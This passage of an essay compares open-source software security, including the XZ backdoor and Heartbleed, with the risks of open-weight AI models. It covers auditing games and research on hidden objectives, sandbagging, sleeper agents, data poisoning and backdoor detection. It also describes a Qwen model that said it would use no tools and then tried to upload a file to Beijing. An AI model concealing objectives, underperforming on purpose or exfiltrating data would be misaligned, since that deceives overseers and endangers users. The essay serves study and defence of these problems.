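XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it without pay. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, traces the attack to October 29, 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement. Collin accepted more improvements from Jia Tan after that. In the spring and summer of 2022, he received messages under two other names, neither of which appeared elsewhere on the internet, complaining about his slow pace and urging him to hand over to a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023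 they published their first release.

That month the attacker, Jia Tan, also changed the settings of a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs. Its bug reports on XZ, including any that revealed the attack, would now go to Jia Tan.

On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan hid the backdoor, a secret way into a computer, in two files that looked like damaged or compressed test samples, which nobody expects to be able to read. The instructions that activated it were in the next day's packaged release but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look. Some versions of Linux load XZ code into the program that lets administrators log in remotely. On those machines, the backdoor let the attacker run commands without logging in.

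Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logins on his test machines were using too much processing power. His public warning of March 29, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. A memory-checking tool was also reporting errors. Freund traced the delay to the XZ code and at first thought somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, but then saw that the backdoor was in the official release. He warned Debian privately on March 28, and Debian went back to older code the same day. The backdoored versions had been out for less than five weeks and had reached mostly test editions of Linux.

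Supporters of open source can fairly claim this as a success. Freund, who described himself as "not a security researcher", had no connection with XZ and asked nobody's permission. Because the repository was public, he could compare it with the release and point to the line that didn't belong, and another engineer soon wrote a script to detect vulnerable machines. If a dishonest employee had planted the same code in a closed product, a customer might have noticed the delay but would have found its cause much harder to trace.

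It was also a narrow escape, because reviewers had caught nothing in more than two years of Jia Tan's contributions, and the backdoor came to light through a side effect, a half-second delay that a more skilful attacker might have avoided. The attacker got in because open-source projects accept help from strangers. One exhausted volunteer was maintaining code that a large part of the internet's servers depended on, even though Heartbleed had shown the danger of such an arrangement ten years earlier.

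### Comparing open and closed software

Heartbleed and XZ are famous because they were unusual, so they cannot show whether open software is safer on average. Schryen tried to measure this with 17 widely used packages, choosing open and closed products that did the same jobs, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer, or the Apache web server and Microsoft's. He collected each package's published vulnerabilities from a US government database at the end of January 2009, then searched by hand for patches.

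| Measure (typical package) | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of vulnerabilities, out of 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share that were highly severe | 30.3% | 46.0% |
| Share with no patch | 17.6% | 30.4% |

Open software did better on all three measures, but the two differences in severity were not statistically significant. The patching figures varied so widely among closed products that their average is a poor summary. For example, Microsoft had left 66% of the vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7 unpatched but only 4% of those in Office 2003. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open, although open development seemed to prevent extremely bad patching.

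The study covered only 17 packages and could easily have missed a moderate advantage, so it is better evidence against a large advantage than against any advantage at all. It also counts only published flaws. Firefox had 167 and Internet Explorer 74, which could mean that Firefox had more flaws or that more people were finding them. In 12 of the 17 packages, new vulnerabilities kept appearing at a steady rate, with no sign that years of scrutiny had left fewer to find.

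Anderson gives a theoretical reason to expect a small difference. He starts from a standard model of software testing, in which people find the easy bugs first and the rest take longer and longer to find. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance of finding a security failure in the next hour is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was initially.

Now suppose that closing the source makes every bug λ times harder to find. The defenders' *t* hours are equivalent to only *t*/λ hours with the source, so they leave more bugs behind, and an hour of fully effective searching would succeed with probability λ*K*/*t*. But the attacker can't read the source either, so an hour of their work is equivalent to only 1/λ of an effective hour. Their chance of success per hour is therefore *K*/*t*, the same as with open source, because openness helps both sides equally. If λ is 5,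 defenders who have worked for 10,000 hours have done the equivalent of 2,000 hours with the source. The attacker faces a buggier program but searches it at a fifth of the speed.

Anderson did not think this settled the matter. The result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. He offered the result as a way to identify what makes a difference in practice, which is whatever breaks those assumptions.

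Instant repair is the least realistic of these assumptions. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks exploited flaws that already had patches. Bugs are also not always independent. After researchers published the first attacks on the processors that protect cash-machine PINs, many more followed and made the technology largely ineffective. Some testers may also find more bugs per hour than others. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so by the model it should have been that much more reliable, but both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson inferred that Linux had compensated for having fewer users through better code or more effective testing, which is modest evidence for Raymond's view.

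Attackers also have an advantage whether code is open or closed. In Anderson's example, a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one and will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has about a one in a thousand chance of finding that same bug.

In this model, AI tools that search code for flaws count as extra hours of testing. If both sides have them, the balance need not change, as long as repairs keep up with discoveries. But faster searching gives maintainers more reports to check, and Collin, a volunteer, was already behind on his.

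### Whether the lesson carries over to AI

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer security term for warning a vendor about a flaw before telling the public. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model to prove the first point, and one of them objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

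In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that both sides had borrowed too freely from other fields. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on facts that vary from field to field. For attackers, they asked whether the attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, the main questions were whether a good defence exists and what it costs to put in place everywhere.

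Disclosing flaws is unusually useful to defenders in software, because a patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and can spread automatically. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Publishing blueprints for a uranium centrifuge is worse still, because they help someone make a bomb but do not help anyone build a better shelter.

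Shevlane and Dafoe expected much misuse of AI to resemble the locks more than the software, because AI can take the place of a person in ordinary social life. In their example, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to escape detection.

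They also answered the argument that a release does little harm if somebody else will soon publish something similar. Like the marginal-risk test, that argument can be used to justify every release in a series, so they would instead ask what rule we would want all researchers to follow.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open research, which might outweigh the harm. The argument is also weaker when an attacker uses a model to break into computers, because the flaw is in ordinary software, which its maintainers can patch. The argument is stronger for fraud, and strongest for biological weapons, since some viruses have no vaccine.

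### When many eyes have worked

In software, public scrutiny has led to repairs when five conditions held:

- People could read the code. Jia Tan got as far as they did by hiding the backdoor in files that people could not read, and a model's weights are more like those files than like source code.
- Somebody had a reason to look. Anderson observes that a component's safety depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, and that volunteers generally fix only the failures that irritate them. Less visible parts need people who are paid to check them.
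- A few people could write the fix without rebuilding the whole program. Heartbleed needed one extra check, and for XZ it was enough to go back to an earlier version.
- There was a channel to deliver the fix. Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, contacting some later than others so that they could compare the two groups. The warning increased patching by 47%, so many operators had apparently missed one of the most publicised flaws in the internet's history.
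- Users wanted the fix. A leaking server put its owner's secrets at risk along with everybody else's, so even the slowest operators had something to gain from updating, which isn't true of someone who keeps a model because it will help with an attack.

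## What outsiders can find in released weights

Inspecting a language model's weights is mostly a matter of experiment. A programmer who read the right lines of OpenSSL could see that a check was missing, but someone who suspects that a model favours one country, or hides a skill, can't look up the instruction that makes it do so. They have to guess what the model might do, design a test and watch the result. People who have the weights can run many more of these experiments.

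### Experiments that need the weights

A researcher with the weights can record a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They can also change some activations partway through and see whether the answer changes, which helps distinguish parts of the model that cause a behaviour from parts that are only correlated with it. They can train a variant and compare it with the original, or give the model raw text without the speaker markers that many chat services add automatically. Other people can repeat the work on an identical copy.

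Activations are hard to interpret because a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated tasks. To separate these roles, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. They then guess a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly.

Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, trained two sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, these were the first public sparse autoencoders for a true reasoning model, or for any model that large. Early experiments indicated that R1's internal workings differ from those of models that don't reason this way. Most independent researchers would struggle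 to run R1, as Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* acknowledges, so the company also published databases of the texts that activate each feature.

Other researchers have compared a model before and after reasoning training, which requires the weights of both versions. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes small add-ons that approximate what the training changed. Some of the features they captured governed hesitation in the model's reasoning. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model gave shorter responses and lost only a little accuracy.

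The most practical finding about R1 concerns censorship. Some of the censorship is visible to anyone who can read the model's written reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its answers on 99 heavily censored topics, such as the Hong Kong protests, and in nearly every case the reasoning contained far more of the relevant words. But text alone can't show whether the censorship is in the weights or in a filter around them. Outsiders could investigate that with R1, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains, but in a closed model they can't see where the model ends and the filter begins. Some groups then fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and others edited the weights most closely associated with the censorship. Both methods produced versions that refused fewer political questions and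 kept most of their other abilities.

This case is good evidence for the many-eyes claim. Outsiders found a fault that the developer had no wish to fix, worked out where it came from and published repaired versions without needing permission. The fault was easy to notice, though, since any user who asked about the protests would see it. Faults that appear only in rare circumstances are harder to find, and researchers have planted such faults in models to test whether auditors can find them.

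### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit a long list of biases in reward models, for example by recommending films nobody had asked about, and to deny doing so. Reward models score a language model's answers during a common stage of training, which pushes the language model towards higher scores. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the hidden objective.

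Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, which shows more clearly which tools mattered. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. The agents could chat with the model, examine its features and search its training data. The features and training data were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be inflated.

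In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to pursue a hidden objective, much as in the original experiment, and released both the model and its training data. After they trained the model to keep its objective secret, questioning almost never got it to reveal the objective. But a sparse autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama contained a feature that became active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places. The same feature was active on the training documents that described the biases.

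Those documents made the clue understandable. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to chemistry terms and other technical writing. An auditor with only the weights would have found a link between chemistry, films and decimal places, and might well have dismissed it as noise. The researchers aren't sure that the feature would have led a team to the answer.

In Anthropic's experiment, the agents found a lead in the weights and used the training data to explain it. Open-weight releases usually omit that data, so the public has less to work with than the agents did. The experiment therefore supports openness as the Open Source Initiative defines it better than it supports publishing weights alone.

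### How often auditors succeed

Testing one model with one secret can't show how well auditing works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, and trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of a dozen extra tools. After each examination it could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

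The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, had the suspect model continue them as raw text, and gave the investigator the results. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than this. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models with stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone, partly because it followed false leads from noisy results.

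This is discouraging for people hoping to find flaws by looking inside a model, but less so for supporters of open weights, because the best tool requires control over the raw text that enters the model. A downloaded copy always allows that control, while a chat service may not. The planted behaviours may also have been unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning of this kind tends to leave clear traces.

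*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested similar tools on faults that nobody had planted, such as an odd coding mistake. An AI predictor read a transcript and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. None of three tools for reading activations improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the behaviour and the suspected cause, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues still think such tools can help where nobody can rerun the prompt to check, but they would treat claims about causes as only suggestive.

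Auditors do worst against people who are trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which one team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, and gave their best answers only if the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

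The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, still worse than chance. But training on a single correct worked example made both sandbagging models show their full ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Someone who only wants to know how capable a model is doesn't need that proof, though, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run this test.

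### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might fix many of these failures, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no tool can. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. It could then sell this service to applicants.

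Honest training produces a classifier *h*, while the dishonest company produces a classifier *h̃* and a key. Anyone with the key can change any input *x* slightly to get an input *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) is the opposite of *h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem) can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing.

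How well the company can hide a backdoor depends on what the bank can see. If the bank can only send inputs and look at outputs, the company can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but practically impossible to forge. The altered model checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid signature and, if they do, flips its answer. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see this happen. Some such backdoors also survive further training.

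If the bank has the weights, the proof covers only two simple types of network: random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of a standard kind (ReLU). Training either type starts by drawing some of the weights at random. The dishonest company draws them from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that telling it from the honest one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The company otherwise follows the honest procedure, and even publishing the training data wouldn't expose the change.

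Neither type of network resembles a modern language model. Mathematicians have since extended the result, as Khilar (2026) recounts in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. One proof covers image classifiers, and another covers a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the backdoor. These proofs show that no general method can certify every network as clean from its weights alone, and that a user who distrusts the developer would need evidence about how the training was done. They don't show that any released model contains such a backdoor.

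Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more hopeful result about attackers who can influence training only by labelling some of the examples. Such an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs should set off the backdoor. If training on a given number of labelled examples installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for any defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this, as the only rules the defender couldn't reconstruct came from attacks that had failed.

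Kaneko assumes that the defender has as many labelled triggers as the attacker used, but someone who has just downloaded a model usually has none. The proof also doesn't cover a developer who tampers with the random numbers or writes the backdoor straight into the weights. An outsider can hope to uncover a backdoor that a third party slipped into the training data, but has much less assurance against a dishonest developer.

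### Poisoned data and sleeper agents

Third parties can influence training data because much of it comes from the public web. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a cue appeared. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the cue could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions, so the models passed standard safety tests. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. However, the researchers had planted it by fine-tuning, which left open how much an attacker could do through web pages.

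Researchers at first measured poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that 0.001% was enough for a lasting effect, which would still be a lot of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, then showed that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever the input contained a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

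Gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, and the largest of these models was far smaller than today's best. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. But in the more recent *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a small amount of poison in the early training data gave AI agents harmful hidden behaviours that survived ordinary later training, and the attacks succeeded more often in larger models.

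A developer can therefore release a backdoored model without knowing it. If outsiders had the training data, they could search it for poisoned examples. Without the data, they have to find the backdoor in the model itself.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for backdoored models. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored ones tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner prompts a suspect model with the special markers from its chat format until it repeats fragments of that text. It then tries pieces of the fragments as possible triggers, checking whether the model's attention fixes on the piece almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and whether its output becomes unusually predictable. A rough match is often enough, because part of a trigger can set off the backdoor. Microsoft tested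 models with up to 14 billion weights. By Khilar's account, the scanner caught 36 of 41 sleeper agents and raised no false alarms.

This method of detecting backdoors works only on models whose files the user has, so being able to use it is a real benefit of open weights. Microsoft says it works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds. One problem is a trigger that is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter would reveal it when left to generate text freely. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

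Khilar, an independent researcher, has come closer to reading a trigger straight from the weights, without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the fine-tuned suspect, Δ*W* = *W* − *W*₀. It then gives each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary a score *s* for how strongly the change acts on it in the early layers. Harmless fine-tuning raises many of the same scores, so Khilar calculates (*s* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of that score across several harmless fine-tunes, and picks the word that stands out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 candidates.

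The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted in two small models. It found none when the attacker knew about the method and trained the model to evade it, which had no downside for the attacker. It also can't check the original model, so its users have to trust that model. Backdoors may be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites another technique that perfectly separated poisoned from clean add-ons for models with 1.5 billion weights but did only somewhat better than guessing at 7 billion.

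Finding a trigger is also different from finding the part of the model to repair. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly reports that, in models that switch from English to French or German at a trigger, some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the behaviour. Someone who finds a backdoor's trigger may therefore know which phrase to avoid but not which weights to change, unlike a Linux maintainer, who usually knows what to change after finding the faulty line.

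### Who does the looking

Anthropic says it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful experiments. The auditors in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models, and most of their verdicts were wrong. At the same rate of 48 hours per model, examining each of the more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen once would take about 4,000 people a full year.

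Most derivatives have too few users to need an audit, but auditing only the famous originals isn't enough. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many parties, any of which could add a backdoor. A model's popularity also doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected it. By the same paper's count, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, but downloads show only that people wanted to use the model.

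Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. Much of the other work on open models tests methods rather than the models as released. AuditBench, the sandbagging game and the open hidden-objective experiment all used versions of Llama 3.3 70B in which the researchers had planted the faults themselves. Many of these researchers work for the UK government or for Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed.

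Everyone who runs a model would benefit from a thorough audit, but each user can wait for somebody else to pay for it. Similar incentives left OpenSSL short of money. AI investigators could make audits much cheaper. The investigators in Anthropic's experiment and in AuditBench ran on models from 2025, and stronger models would probably do better. Somebody would still have to pay for the computing, choose which models to examine and check the results.

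### Vetted access to closed models

Outsiders can find some flaws without the weights. Casper and colleagues recount that in April 2025 outsiders noticed an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Souly and colleagues could repeat some of their poisoning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it.

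A developer can also give selected outsiders much more than customers get, including activations, versions without safeguards and the training data. Government tests of models' hacking ability are one form of this vetted access. In some ways it can go deeper than a download, because an auditor could search training data that the developer can't publish. Searching the training data was one of the two things that mattered most when Anthropic's agents looked for the hidden objective. Vetted access also doesn't put a dangerous model into circulation.

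The objection to audits by invitation is that the developer controls them. The company can choose the auditors, limit their time, decide what they may examine and publish, and decline to invite them back after an embarrassing report. It can also change the model afterwards, so that the findings no longer describe what customers use. A small group of auditors may also miss things. One of the four teams in the hidden-objective experiment failed to find the objective, so a company that had picked one team at random would have had a one-in-four chance of missing it.

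A list of approved auditors would probably also have left out some people who turned out to be useful, such as Khilar, who is not affiliated with an institution, and Andres Freund, who found the XZ backdoor.

Regulators could remove some of these weaknesses by choosing the auditors themselves, setting a minimum level of access and guaranteeing the right to publish. Auditors of closed models would still benefit from practising on open ones, since a method is hard to trust until people have tried it on models with known faults. But the practice models don't have to be the most powerful available. Researchers have used Llama 3.3 70B for much of this work, so the need for practice models is a weak reason to release the weights of each new and stronger model.

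## Why a known flaw stays in the copies already released

Finding a flaw in a model helps only if somebody repairs the copies people use. The developer of a closed model can repair every copy at once because they all run on machines it controls, but once a model's weights are released, its developer has to persuade strangers to replace their copies. Some of them may keep the old version because they prefer it with the flaw.

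### From discovery to repair

A researcher might find a phrasing that gets a model to answer questions it normally refuses, and report it privately to the developer. If the model is closed, engineers can add a filter that blocks the phrasing, retrain the model, or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Every user's next request then goes to the repaired system. Users don't have to know about the flaw or install anything, and the developer can finish the repair before making the flaw public.

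Such a repair may not hold, since people will look for other jailbreaks, but the company can respond to each new one in the same way.

Customers can also lose all access to a closed model. In June 2026 a government order pulled Anthropic's newest models days after launch, and customers who had built on them lost access overnight, according to a post summarised in PulseAugur's *Government Order Pulls Anthropic Models, Fuels Open-Weight AI Debate*.

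The developer of an open-weight model can also train a corrected version, publish the new files and announce them. Each user then has to notice the announcement, decide that the flaw matters, download the files and check that the new version still does their work, since retraining can change other behaviour. The download alone can be slow. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. Downloading it at 100 megabits per second would take about a day and a half.

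Derivative models delay the repair further. Someone who runs a compressed version has to wait until somebody compresses the corrected one. Someone who fine-tuned the old weights will usually have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version, because the flaw and their own changes are mixed together in the same numbers. If the maker of a derivative no longer maintains it, its users get no repair unless they switch to another model.

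The developer also can't tell how far the repair has spread. Download counts are unreliable, because one download can supply a thousand machines and an automated system may fetch the same file every night. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Researchers could use these to find public derivatives that probably inherited a flaw. But the methods need the weights, so they can't find a copy on somebody's private server.

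### A flaw in Qwen

In one case from October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere, which sells its own models, reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere had given the model the defensive task of writing a rule to detect malicious downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud storage. The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection.

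Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a normal rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Outside researchers thought it was probably a quirk left over from training rather than espionage, and Cohere could not tell which it was. In *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, Constantin (2026) quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". That warning is broad for such a rare event, and it comes from a competitor. Still, if the rate were the same in everyday work, a company whose agents made a million calls a month could see up to ten attempts in that time.

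By then the model had been on Hugging Face for two months. People had downloaded it more than three million times and made many compressed versions and programming variants, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), and Alibaba had not commented by October 27. Even if Alibaba had issued a correction promptly, somebody else would have had to replace each of those versions.

### Who wants the flaw gone

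The Qwen flaw puts the person running the model at risk, since their files might be leaked. They therefore have good reason to install a corrected version, and until one exists they can disconnect the model from the internet. Most software bugs, including Heartbleed, also put the people running the software at risk, which gives them a reason to fix it.

Misuse is different because it harms someone other than the person running the model. A fraudster whose model writes convincing scam messages does not regard that as a flaw and will keep the version that does it. A shop whose customers can talk its assistant into writing threats will want the weakness repaired, but a stalker who has downloaded the same model will not. Whether a copy gets repaired therefore depends on whether the person who controls it wants the flaw gone.

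Flaws can also persist in ordinary software. Criminals take over poorly protected cameras and home routers and use them to attack other people, and the owners may never notice. These owners have little reason to hurry, but they don't object to a repair, so the manufacturer can update the devices automatically. Automatic updates can't fix a model that someone is using to commit fraud, because that person will turn them off.

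The distinction also affects when a researcher should publish. Software researchers usually keep a flaw secret until a patch exists, and the danger then falls as users install it. With a misuse flaw in released weights, publication never becomes safe, because the people who would exploit the flaw can read the announcement and go back to the old files. But if the researcher keeps quiet, the shop won't know that it needs to update.

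Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they improve because nobody can revoke or update them after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Nvidia replies that people can misuse any powerful technology, including closed models. That is true, but it doesn't address Amodei's point about what anyone can do once misuse has started.

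### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model runs in 10,000 places and that 200 of these deployments belong to people who want a flaw its developer has just corrected. Of the other users who still have the old version, half update every 60 days. After *t* days, the number of unrepaired copies is

200 + 9,800 × (1/2)^(*t*/60)

| Days since the repair | Ordinary copies still unrepaired | Hostile copies still unrepaired | Hostile share of unrepaired copies |
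|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| 60 | 4,900 | 200 | 4% |
| 120 | 2,450 | 200 | 8% |
| 180 | 1,225 | 200 | 14% |
| 360 | 153 | 200 | 57% |

After 180 days, 1,225 ordinary copies and all 200 hostile ones are unrepaired. The developer could truthfully announce that almost 86% of deployments had the fix, although deliberate misuse had not fallen at all. If ordinary users updated faster, with half of those remaining doing so every 30 days, only 153 of their copies would be unrepaired after 180 days, but all 200 hostile copies still would be.

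Once the developer of a closed model fixes it on the server, no unrepaired copies remain. The 200 can still look for another jailbreak or move to an open-weight model.

The example favours open models in two ways. It assumes that ordinary users keep updating at a steady pace, whereas Heartbleed patching stalled after about two weeks. It also keeps the hostile group at 200, although anyone who learns of the flaw can still find the old files and join. But it may overstate the danger by treating every hostile copy as equally dangerous, since most of the 200 might do very little with theirs.

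### Attempts to take models back

Companies have tried to withdraw models several times, beginning with one that Meta had not meant to publish. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence. A week later, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, somebody posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. People soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests.

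One of these requests, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, dated March 20, 2023, is public. In it, a firm acting for Meta asked GitHub to cut off access to LLaMA through one repository (a project's collection of files) and alleged that most copies of that repository infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, but this did not affect BitTorrent or the files that people had already saved. In June, two US senators complained to Mark Zuckerberg that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

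In August 2024 the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from the Hugging Face page of Runway, the company that created it. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people had downloaded it more than six million times in the previous month. Its training data came from a collection containing hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material, and offenders were using the model to make more. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model, and Runway did not answer the magazine's questions.

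The removal made the model only slightly harder to get. The model-sharing site Civitai still offered it, along with hundreds of derivatives, and by September 7 a volunteer's copy was on Hugging Face itself. In April 2025, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page for that copy showed 3.77 million downloads over about a month. In November it still showed 2.36 million.

Microsoft withdrew parts of VibeVoice eleven days after releasing it, too late to stop others from distributing them. The software, released on August 25, 2025, turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company announced on September 5 that people had used the software in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the text-to-speech code. It also deleted the larger of the two speech models. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, the description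 of an unofficial mirror, traces the mirror's copy to a user who had uploaded the complete larger model on September 4, and reports that other volunteers restored the missing code.

In autumn 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, after the model invented sexual assault allegations against a US senator. Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025) reports Google's explanation that it had never meant Gemma for consumers or factual questions. Removing it was a sensible response to careless use, because the people most likely to be misled were using the website. But *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* notes that developers could still download the models, and a downloaded copy was just as likely to invent the same story.

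None of these withdrawals removed the model from use. They may have discouraged some casual users, but the evidence for that is weak. Downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell, but people may have moved to newer image generators that had come out in the meantime.

### What licences can do

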